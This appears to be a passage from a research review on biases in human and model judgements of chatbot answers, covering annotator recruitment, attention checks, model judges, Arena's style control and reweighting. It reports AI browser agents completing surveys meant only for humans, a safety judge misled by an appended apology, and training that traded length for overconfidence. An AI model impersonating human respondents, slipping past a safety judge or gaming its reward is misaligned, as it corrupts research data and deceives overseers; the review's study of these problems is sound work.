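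False locations tend to make differences between countries look smaller. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that 20% of the people recorded in country X really live in Y. Model A's measured win rate in X would fall from 60% to 56.4%, and the measured gap between the countries would shrink from 18 points to 14.4. If those people instead chose between the models at random, A's measured rate in X would be 58%.

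False locations can also create an apparent difference between groups where none exists. If careless workers pretend to be American because American tasks pay more, a study could wrongly find that Americans are worse at noticing factual errors. Attention checks would help remove careless workers, but not careful workers who give a false location.

### Bias to remove or disagreement to keep

Whether researchers should remove regional differences depends partly on what they asked annotators to judge. Beck distinguishes objective tasks, where researchers seek one true label, from "perspectivist" tasks, where they treat disagreement as information. If annotators in one country miss more false claims because the answers are in their second language, the difference is an error, and keeping it makes the ranking worse.

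The case for keeping annotators' differences in the data is strongest for questions of value. No additional fact would settle whether a grieving person should receive a religious or a secular reply, and an average of the two preferences may please nobody. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting how well an AI judge agrees with each group separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers can't serve people with different values unless their data record those differences.

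There are good reasons not to preserve every difference between annotators. A developer that offers everyone the same model must choose how it behaves, and separate rankings for many small groups would be mostly noise. Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM to record disagreement, also question whether all preferences should influence a model, since some conflict with a person's own interests or with other people's.

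A follow-up experiment suggests that people's shared preferences may matter more than their differences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years. Participants compared an ordinary version of Llama with one trained on everyone's earlier ratings and another that also adapted to each individual. Compared with the ordinary version, they rated the one trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the individually adapted one 5.8 points higher.

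About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without adapting the model to individuals. This doesn't prove that the diversity of the training data helped, because the researchers didn't train a comparable model on ratings from a single country. Both new versions also gave longer, more flattering answers, which accounts for some of their appeal.

Country is also a crude way to divide people. A model adapted to the average Indian preference could suit a secular student in Delhi no better than the original. Even detailed profiles predict individual choices poorly. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and written values, then showed it the participant's four conversations. It picked that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated annotators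 would therefore be a poor replacement for people in countries a study missed.

Researchers can sometimes test whether a regional difference in judgements is an error by translating the answers into annotators' first languages, allowing more time or providing a reliable source for checking facts. If the difference disappears, it probably came from the conditions of the task. If it remains among people who understand the answers and agree on the facts, it more likely reflects their values, and removing it would mean choosing one group's values over another's.

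## Controls while judgements are being collected

If annotators always see model A's answer before model B's, researchers can't tell whether they preferred A or just the first answer. Researchers can prevent this at almost no expense by randomizing the order of the answers. Other controls are expensive, and some remove careless annotators but don't reduce a bias that careful annotators share.

### Choosing the annotators

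The simplest filter, which admits only workers with high approval rates on past work, does little to keep out careless work. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) used a strict version on Mechanical Turk, requiring workers in the United States with over 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They asked 276 such workers to rate how much information two summaries shared. The workers' agreement was barely better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08.

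The researchers got much higher agreement by testing workers first. In four rounds of 50, workers learned six criteria for a good summary, restated the instructions in their own words and judged three summaries. Of the 200 workers, 26 passed an attention check and made at most one mistake, measured against the researchers' own answers. Twelve workers then completed a second test, an hour of further rating to measure endurance. Eight of these finished the later task on shared information, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.53.

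Finding the 12 workers cost $514, or about $43 each. Workers also bore some of the cost, because the first test paid $1, or $2 an hour by the paper's calculation.

Workers who agree with one another may still be wrong. On a sample of 50 questions, the qualified workers' scores correlated only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or absent. This result is no evidence that the tests selected accurate workers.

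Such tests suit questions with right answers. In a study of preferences, admitting only people who agree with the researchers' answers could remove the differences the study is meant to measure.

Quotas prevent composition effects by fixing how many annotators come from each country. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how researchers on Prolific can set the number of participants, their country and one of three sampling methods. Recruitment takes longer in countries where the platform has few members, and a quota doesn't control what kind of people join the platform in each country.

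Quotas also rely on accurate locations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found people trading Mechanical Turk worker identities on Facebook. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little English.

Researchers can compare a participant's recorded country with the rough location given by their IP address, and look for clusters of similar addresses. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two platforms, admitting only US participants with approval rates above 98%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related addresses, while on Prolific none did. Such clusters may come from one group running many accounts, or from a university or shared office. A VPN can defeat these checks, and researchers need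 participants' consent to record addresses.

### Setting up the comparison

Researchers hide the models' names because source labels can change how people judge the same text. This takes little effort, but they must also remove any sentence in an output that identifies the model or its maker.

Shuffling the order of the answers controls for position bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. If they chose it 52.6% of the time, a model whose answers were always shown second would gain about 18 points on Arena's scale. Stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers, so position may not explain the whole gap.

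Researchers sometimes set a minimum reading time so that annotators don't judge answers by appearance alone, but the evidence for this is weak. When Zhang, Mille and colleagues kept only workers who had spent longer than the expected reading time and finished at least three tasks, 25 of the 276 remained, and agreement hardly changed. The recorded time may not have been reading time, since the 2021 study of GPT-2's stories found that workers can have several tasks open at once. Workers could also do other tasks during a forced delay, and the delay would be expensive. At the 130 words a minute that Zhang, Mille and colleagues assumed, two 300-word answers take 4.6 minutes to read, which costs $1.15 at $15 an hour.

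Separate questions about accuracy and style can reduce the halo effect, but only if annotators check the facts. Wu and Aji's crowd workers scored accuracy separately and still missed obvious errors. It is better to give a second group the accuracy question and a reliable source to check answers against, though researchers then have to pay two groups to read every answer.

Launching a task at different times and on different days reduces the influence of whoever is online at any one time. Zhang, Mille and colleagues ran four rounds partly for this reason. In each round of 50 workers, between five and eight passed the first test. Chance easily explains this variation, although rounds this small could miss a real difference. Spreading the launches makes a study slower, and it helps only if every batch contains all the models in equal proportion. If annotators judge model A on Monday and model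 B on Thursday, differences between the days will look like differences between the models.

### Training

Short training has modest effects. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether each of five texts was written by a person or by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. The researchers tested three kinds of training on 390 workers each, and another 390 workers had no training.

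| Training | What workers did first | Accuracy | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | Read which features help and which mislead | 52% | $1.25 |
| Examples | Judged three texts and saw the answers explained | 55% | $1.75 |
| Comparison | Did the same with three pairs of texts | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the examples improved overall accuracy significantly, and none of the methods did so reliably for all three kinds of text. The examples raised accuracy by five points but cost 40% more per worker. They changed what workers paid attention to more than they changed accuracy. In a sample of workers' comments, the share about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

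Longer practice with feedback seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end. Without immediate feedback, participants were wrong more often than right when they felt most confident.

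Feedback also weakened participants' misleading tendency to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.9 times higher when they found the human text easier to read, compared with 3.4 times higher with feedback.

Long experience may help even more. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that five expert annotators detected AI-written articles with high accuracy, while non-experts did little better than chance.

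Detecting machine-written text is a different skill from choosing the better of two machine-written answers. The same training with feedback could plausibly teach annotators to find factual errors, because researchers can tell them whether they were right. It is unsuitable for questions of taste or value, where the feedback would only teach annotators the researchers' preferences.

### Checks during the work

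An attention check is an instruction that only a careful reader will follow, such as to ignore the question and pick a particular answer. In the summary study, 62 of the 200 workers failed one. Excluding them raised average alpha in the qualification task from 0.25 to 0.41. Such a check takes seconds and catches people who do not read, but it does not catch careful readers who prefer confident answers.

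Items with known answers, such as a pair of outputs in which one has a confirmed error, test judgement more directly. Suppose annotators must get at least six of eight such items right. Someone who guesses has a 14% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. Requiring seven correct answers would cut the guesser's chance to 4%, but would also reject 19% of annotators who are right 90% of the time. Each item also uses paid time that could have gone to a real comparison.

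Repeated items measure whether annotators are consistent, though a consistent annotator can still be biased. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order of the two answers swapped. People gave the same verdict over 90% of the time, so position rarely decided their choice.

Researchers can catch people who rush by measuring the time between submissions, as Karpinska and colleagues did. They should also compare how many people each check removes in each country. If the checks are in English and second-language readers fail more of them, excluding those readers could create or hide a difference between countries.

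### Annotators who use a language model

Some annotators let a language model answer for them. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers did so in a text summarisation task. Asking them not to, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate.

Xu and Malkin provide newer figures, from July and August 2025. They gave participants a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and flagged anyone who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is more useful because Mechanical Turk has closed, but only four of 50 participants were flagged there, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 19%.

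When the researchers asked another 50 Prolific participants to agree not to use AI, they flagged nobody for using it. The drop from four people to none could be chance, but the request is easy to add. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

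Fast completion is a poor sign that a worker used a language model. Suspected users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for other participants, although the difference was not significant. Yet many researchers look for fast answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

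All these figures concern annotators' written answers. An annotator can also ask a chatbot which of two model outputs is better and click on its choice without pasting anything. To detect this, researchers can record whether annotators copy the outputs, and can ask for a written reason on a few items. Neither method will catch someone who photographs the screen and types the reason by hand.

AI agents that operate a web browser could complete surveys in place of people. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of such agents among their participants, so in February 2026 they tested three, with 90 attempts each. Gemini's agent refused every time, Claude's completed the survey 35 times and Perplexity's 28 times. When the survey asked for human answers only, Claude's agent never completed it and Perplexity's did so in seven of 30 attempts. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent acknowledged that it was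 an AI. This is limited reassurance, because someone determined to cheat could instruct an agent to lie.

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat already is. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood demonstrated an agent that evaded standard detection methods. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that his article and two later ones overstate the danger. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots so far. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, but an outside researcher called the analysis "rigorous". She saw fraud by people, sometimes with a language model's help, as part of a broader problem.

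When annotators consult a model, its suggestions can change their judgements considerably. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main part of the experiment, five people labelled the themes in each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York. Without help, a majority chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the researchers displayed them.

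The suggestions saved no time, but they made annotators more confident. Annotators who saw them failed comprehension checks no more often than the others, so such checks would not reveal the suggestions' influence.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 using the majority's labels as the correct answers. Its average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels were the same both times. The task was subjective, so the assisted labels were not necessarily worse, but they no longer provided an independent test of the model.

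### Experts as a replacement

Experts are most useful for judging accuracy, though Wu and Aji's experts shared the crowd's taste for long answers.

Experts also disagree with one another. Three specialists in text generation repeated the endurance task, which asked how well summaries captured an article's main points. The highest agreement between any two of them was 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.55 among the qualified crowd workers. What counts as a main point is partly a matter of opinion, so the specialists may have had good reasons to differ. But researchers who hired only one of them would have mistaken that person's view for the view of experts in general.

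Experts are also expensive. Those who detected AI-written articles earned $2 per text, while Clark and colleagues paid untrained workers 25 cents. The texts and tasks differed, so the eightfold gap is only a rough guide to how much more experts cost.

A study can keep costs down by having two or three experts check the facts while ordinary users say which answer they prefer. Replacing the users with experts would measure experts' preferences instead, and experts may not want the same things from an answer as users do.

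### Language models as judges

A language model can compare thousands of answers quickly and usually costs less than paying people to do it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions four assumptions behind using models as judges: that they can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that their use can safely expand, and that they are cost-effective.

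Their criticism of the first assumption concerns the human scores that researchers use to validate a model judge. In SummEval, a common benchmark, people rated several summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. In later studies, models rated one summary at a time or compared two, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100 and with different definitions of fluency. A high correlation with the human scores is hard to interpret because the people and the models were given different tasks.

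On the second assumption, the paper reviews evidence that model judges share several human biases, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and recognisable names. Adding an apology to a dangerous request can make a safety judge classify it as harmless. The paper objects to expanding the use of model judges because a model tends to favour answers from its own family. This matters most when developers use related models to write training data and evaluate the result.

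Much of this evidence comes from older models, but the problems persist. *DIAL* (September 2026) still proposes a correction for position bias and uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring model judges closer to human preferences.

Biases that people and models share may also differ in strength. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted answers with plain prose in 30 pairs. Four of five model judges chose the formatted version almost every time, while two human annotators chose it 63% and 50% of the time. But two people are too few to represent readers in general, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people liked added structure about as much as reward models did. In *PARIKSHA*, when both answers contained invented content, the model judge picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

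The study with the qualified crowd workers also provides the strongest evidence in favour of model judges. On its 50 questions about shared information, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.83 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.96). The task required careful reading of two short texts, and boredom does not make a model read less carefully.

Chehbouni and colleagues accept that model judges are generally cheaper, but point to crowd workers' lost income and to energy use. They also note that researchers once praised Mechanical Turk as cheap and scalable, before the quality of its data declined. That history is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that model judges will get worse.

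Model judges therefore suit narrow questions on which researchers have checked them against careful human answers. A model's answer about what people in a particular country prefer is only a prediction, and researchers still need to test it by asking those people.

### A protocol for comparing two countries

Suppose researchers want to know whether people in Britain and India differ in how often they prefer model A to model B. They collect 200 prompts in English, half from each country, and have both models answer every prompt in about 130 words of plain prose. Fixing the length and format limits their influence on the judgements, although the result may not hold for answers in the models' usual style. Two experts check the facts in each of the 400 answers, which costs $1,600 at $2 per check.

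To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 50% and 55%, the researchers need about 1,560 independent judgements in each country. If each person judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.05, the formula for grouped answers gives D = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. This raises the requirement in each country to about 3,050 judgements, or 153 people. Recruiting 200 in each allows for people who drop out or fail the checks. The correlation is a guess that a pilot study should test. If it were 0.1, the researchers would need 227 people in each country after exclusions.

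The researchers recruit participants from one platform, with the same approval filter and the same age and gender quotas in both countries. They record each participant's education and first language, and compare the participant's IP address with the stated country. They do not use a qualification test, because it could select people who share the researchers' taste.

Each annotator attends two half-hour sessions at least three days apart. The researchers spread the sessions over two weeks and offer morning and evening slots in each country's local time. Every comparison includes both models, so neither can gain an advantage just from being judged on an unusual day.

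Across the two sessions, each participant sees 20 real pairs and eight extra pairs with known answers. The second session also repeats two pairs from the first in reverse order. Participants don't see the models' names, and the answers are shuffled. For each pair, they say which answer they would rather receive, and for four pairs they also write a short reason.

The researchers instruct participants not to use AI. In the final question, they ask whether participants used it and promise that the answer will not affect their pay. The software records copying and pasting. Everyone receives $15 for the hour, including people whose data the researchers later exclude. The 400 participants and the fact-checks cost $7,600 in total, plus the platform's fees.

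Before starting, the researchers write down the rules for excluding people. They exclude anyone who answers fewer than six of the eight known items correctly, whose location does not match, or whose reasons show clear signs of having been pasted. They report how many people each rule removes in each country, and give the result with and without the exclusions.

The experts' fact-checks help explain any difference between the countries. If the difference appears only in pairs where one answer contains an error, one group may have missed more errors. If it also appears in pairs without errors, the groups probably want different things from an answer. If 150 of the 200 pairs are error-free, the smallest gap that could be reliably detected in those pairs is about 5.8 points, compared with 5 points for all 200.

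## Statistical corrections after the judgements are in

Once people have voted, researchers can no longer change the length of the answers or the mix of annotators, but they can still estimate how much these factors affected the result and subtract the effect. This costs far less than collecting new judgements, but each correction relies on assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from the votes alone.

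### How style control works

Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. If models i and j have strengths b_i and b_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j + g·x)))

Here x measures how much longer i's answer is than j's, and g is the effect of that difference on the log-odds. After g and all the strengths are fitted together, the ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

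LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the method on Chatbot Arena, divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 if the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 if they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then standardises the result, so that x is in standard deviations. The full version has four such terms, for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

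Suppose two models are equally good, but one usually writes answers 1.2 standard deviations longer. If g is 0.25, the extra length adds 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 to that model's log-odds of winning. The model wins 57.4% of the votes and, without style control, scores about 52 points higher than the other. With style control, the term g·x accounts for the 0.3, and the two models get the same estimated strength.

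We can separate g from the strengths because the same model's answers vary in length. If a model beats the same opponent more often when its answer is much longer, that is evidence about g. If a model's answers were always exactly 1.2 standard deviations longer than its opponent's, they would provide no such evidence, and we would have to estimate g from contests between other models.

### How Arena's rankings moved

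In LMSYS's 2024 data, g was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. The table shows some models' overall ranks before and after the correction, with ties allowed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
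| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Grok-2 mini fell 12 places, further than any other model LMSYS listed, and GPT-4o mini fell five. This suggests that style had been helping these two small models rank closer to larger ones. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change when both controls were applied. On hard prompts it rose one place, from fourth to third.

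In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added terms for emojis and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With the new terms, Grok-3 and Meta's customised version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. This supports the suspicion that style had raised Llama's score. Its emojis probably contributed little on their own, because the emoji coefficient was only −0.004 once the regression included tone and formatting.

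Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That figure is unadjusted, so the very positive answers may also have come from better models. In the regression, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, against 0.238). Very negative answers also beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some people had asked the models to make fun of them.

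### What Arena corrects for now

Style control appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected those votes differently. This implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. In its 2025 post, Arena promised sentiment control for every category, but the changelog has no entry for it between July 2025 and October 2026.

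In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Since May, the formula for all four rankings has also included a term for each of these biases.

These corrections are easier to justify than a correction for length, since being on the left does not make an answer better. Randomizing the order would cancel out the preference for the left answer anyway, but it would not remove the same-company advantage, which would still help companies whose models people already choose to chat with.

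Arena also discards some votes. A filter for repeated prompts removes around 10% of them, and another filter removes votes in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, which make up under 4%. Since September 2025, a third filter has removed people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This should catch people who click at random, but it could also exclude sincere voters with unusual tastes.

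Other leaderboards control for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for loading time, since people may prefer an answer because it appeared sooner. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code freely available, so anyone can try controlling for other features on Arena's public data.

### Why style control can fail

Longer answers may win partly because they are more useful. Suppose that 20 of the 52 extra points in the earlier example came from helpful detail. The uncorrected ranking would then overrate the wordier model by 32 points, and the corrected one would underrate it by 20. LMSYS notes that an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because it explains its steps. The votes do not show how much of the effect comes from useful detail, so LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials.

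A coefficient also includes the effects of related features that the formula leaves out. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031. Most of the apparent effect of lists therefore came from length, or from something that accompanies length. The coefficient for length could likewise include the effect of a feature the formula does not measure, such as technical vocabulary.

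Conversely, an appealing trait unrelated to the measured features keeps its full effect after correction. None of the terms for length, formatting, emojis and tone measures how certain an answer sounds. If a confident style wins 57% of contests between equally good answers, a model with that style will keep most or all of the 49 rating points it gains.

The formula also uses the same value of g for every prompt. If the true value is 0.4 for essays and 0.1 for programming questions, a shared value of 0.25 corrects too little for essays and too much for programming questions. Arena's decision about its search leaderboard suggests that such differences exist.

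### When one correction creates another bias

Developers can apply the same idea to training by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, using the corrected reward

r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The model was trained four times at each of three penalty weights, λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels, so the penalty rather than training in general caused the change.

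Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in what the model learned to exploit. Traits such as length and confidence tend to occur together and partly predict quality, so a reward model may reward both. When a penalty cancels the reward for length, training can still raise the reward through confidence. Another possible explanation is that a model that must be brief has less room for caveats and for working out the answer, which could make it both more assertive and less accurate.

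Either way, a developer who measured only length would have called the correction a success. Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of existing answers with the corrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. After training, the language model writes different answers, and two reward models may score these differently even if they gave the old answers the same scores.

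A review of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another or lowering quality. This does not mean the methods failed. The review recommends optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting models, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.

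Their experiment was about training, but the same could happen on a leaderboard. Once a ranking removes the advantage of long answers, developers who want to rank higher have more reason to look for another trait that voters like and the formula does not correct for.

### Reweighting the voters

Post-stratification corrects for who voted. Researchers estimate the result separately in each group, then average the groups in proportion to their share of the target population:

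θ_pop = Σ w_g · θ_g

Here θ_g is the result in group g, and w_g is that group's share of the population. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters are under 35, and 60% of them prefer model A to model B. Of the 200 older voters, 45% prefer A. A wins 57% of the raw vote and leads by 49 points on Arena's scale. If 30% of the population is under 35, the corrected figure is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45, or 49.5%, which puts A about 3 points behind.

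The correction makes the result less precise. Each older voter counts 3.5 times and each younger voter 0.375 times, so the result depends heavily on the 200 older voters. The standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 2.5. About 400 votes from a representative sample would have been as precise as these 1,000.

### Partial pooling for small groups

The problem gets worse as researchers define groups more finely. HUMAINE, for example, recruited its British and American participants by age, ethnicity and politics. Combining all three would divide its participants into 96 groups, many of them tiny. Petrova and colleagues instead gave each model an overall strength, plus separate adjustments for a participant's age group, ethnic group and political group. Their formula for model i's advantage over model j is

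η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j) / √3

where θ is a model's overall strength and u is the sum of its three adjustments for that participant. The formula treats ties as a separate outcome, with probabilities proportional to e^η for a win, e^−η for a loss and ν for a tie. For equally strong models, a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%, the rates HUMAINE found for the overall winner and for trust, ethics and safety.

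To keep small groups from producing wild estimates, Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling, which pulls each group's result towards the overall one. In a simple case, if a group's measured difference from the overall score is d, the pooled estimate is

d · τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of d, and τ is the typical size of the true differences between groups. Suppose a model scores 60 points higher in one group than overall, with a standard error of 30 points, and true differences are typically about 15 points. The pooled estimate of the difference is 60 × 225 / (225 + 900), or 12 points. Four times as many votes would halve the standard error to 15 points, and the same measured difference would shrink only to 30 points.

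HUMAINE's model estimates τ from the data, so adjustments are larger for dimensions on which groups really differ, such as age. The model starts from an assumption that differences are small, which before any votes implies a typical adjustment of roughly 17 points on Arena's scale for each of the three dimensions. A small group with unusual tastes will therefore look more average than it is until it has supplied enough votes.

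Petrova and colleagues then weight the adjustments by census shares, as in the post-stratification formula. Because the model only adds the three adjustments together, it cannot represent a preference found only among, for example, young conservatives.

### People whom weights cannot represent

Reweighting cannot recover the views of a group that nobody sampled. If no one over 75 voted, there is no result to multiply by their share of the population. A pooled model can still produce an estimate for them, but that estimate is based on the people who did vote. Similarly, weighting votes to match the US and UK censuses does not show what people in India would prefer.

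Reweighting also doesn't help if a group's volunteers differ from the rest of the group. In the earlier example, 45% of the older voters preferred A. Suppose that only 10% of older people would ever join such a study, and that 30% of the other older people prefer A. The true figure is then 31.5% for older people and 40% for the whole population. Post-stratification would still give 49.5%, and it would count each of the unrepresentative older volunteers 3.5 times.

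More detailed records help only if they include whatever makes the volunteers unusual. If frequent chatbot users have different tastes, researchers could reweight by chatbot use, but only if they knew how often each voter uses chatbots and how common such use is in the population.

### When two votes decide first place

Some researchers test how much a ranking depends on particular votes instead of adjusting the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Because checking every possible set would take far too long, they approximated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores.

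The recalculation means that every reported change is real, although the search may miss others. It takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

Removing two of more than 57,000 votes from one set of Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared answers to carefully written questions, changing the top model took the removal of 83 of 2,575 votes, according to MIT News in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more fragile than those based on language models' judgements.

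The two votes were chosen for their effect, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Removing two votes at random would rarely matter. If a model has won 1,000 of 2,000 contests against equally strong opponents, removing two wins lowers its score by only about a third of a point. Some votes, such as a strong model's loss to a weak one, have more influence, but the leading models must still have been almost level, and a reader who took the confidence intervals seriously would already have considered them tied.

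The percentage is also misleading because most votes on a large leaderboard involve neither of the top two models. In November 2026, Arena's leader was 7 points ahead. If it had 10,000 votes, half of them wins, removing about 200 of the wins would erase that lead. Those 200 votes are 2% of the leader's votes but only 0.002% of Arena's 9.2 million.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because of its expert judges and its prompts. They also found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gaps between models' scores, so the reason may instead be that MT-Bench's top model had a larger lead.

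The method is most useful for finding votes to inspect. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in some influential cases one answer seemed clearly better but the voter had chosen the other, perhaps by a misclick. The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, or having other people review the votes. But the method cannot detect a bias that most voters share, because if thousands of people prefer the longer answer, removing a few votes will not change the ranking.

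### Rules without a single ranking

Style control and HUMAINE's model still assume that, within a group and with style held equal, one number can describe each language model's strength. This assumption fails when preferences form a cycle. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can agree with all three majorities.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, start instead from the margin of victory in each pair:

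M_ij = (wins of i over j − wins of j over i) / number of comparisons

A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins, on average, at least half the time against any opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 1. If three models beat each other in a cycle with equal margins, as in rock, paper, scissors, each gets a probability of one third.

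An example from the paper has three models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, model 1 beats both others and model 2 beats model 3, each time with 80% of the votes. Spanish speakers agree, except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers are 51% of the users, model 1 beats both others overall, and the lottery always picks it. If their share drops by two percentage points, to 49%, the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each, and model 2 about 1% of the time.

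Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which chooses the probabilities to make the worst result in any group as good as possible. In the example, it picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It includes model 2 because, among Spanish speakers, model 2 beats model 3 while model 1 loses to it. The lowest win rate in either group, against any opponent, is then 40%, compared with 20% if everyone gets model 1.

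The researchers also split Arena's votes into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and gave the worst-served group a better guarantee.

Both lotteries also handle near-identical models better than Bradley-Terry does. If a developer enters several copies of one model, the copies split the probability it would have had alone, and the other models' probabilities stay the same. Neither lottery would stop a developer from testing many variants privately and entering only the one that happened to score best.

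A lottery needs more data than a ranking. Bradley-Terry can compare two models through their common opponents, while Khalaf and colleagues treat two models as equal, with a margin of zero, if they have never been compared directly. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, with only about 100 votes per pair on average, and far fewer once researchers divide the votes by language. A lottery is therefore more practical for a short list of leading models. Its output is a set of models with probabilities, which is less helpful to someone who has to choose one model. A company could still use it to decide which models to offer.

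Neither lottery corrects for style. If voters in every language favour confident answers, the margins already reflect that preference, and both lotteries will assign too much probability to the models that benefit from it.
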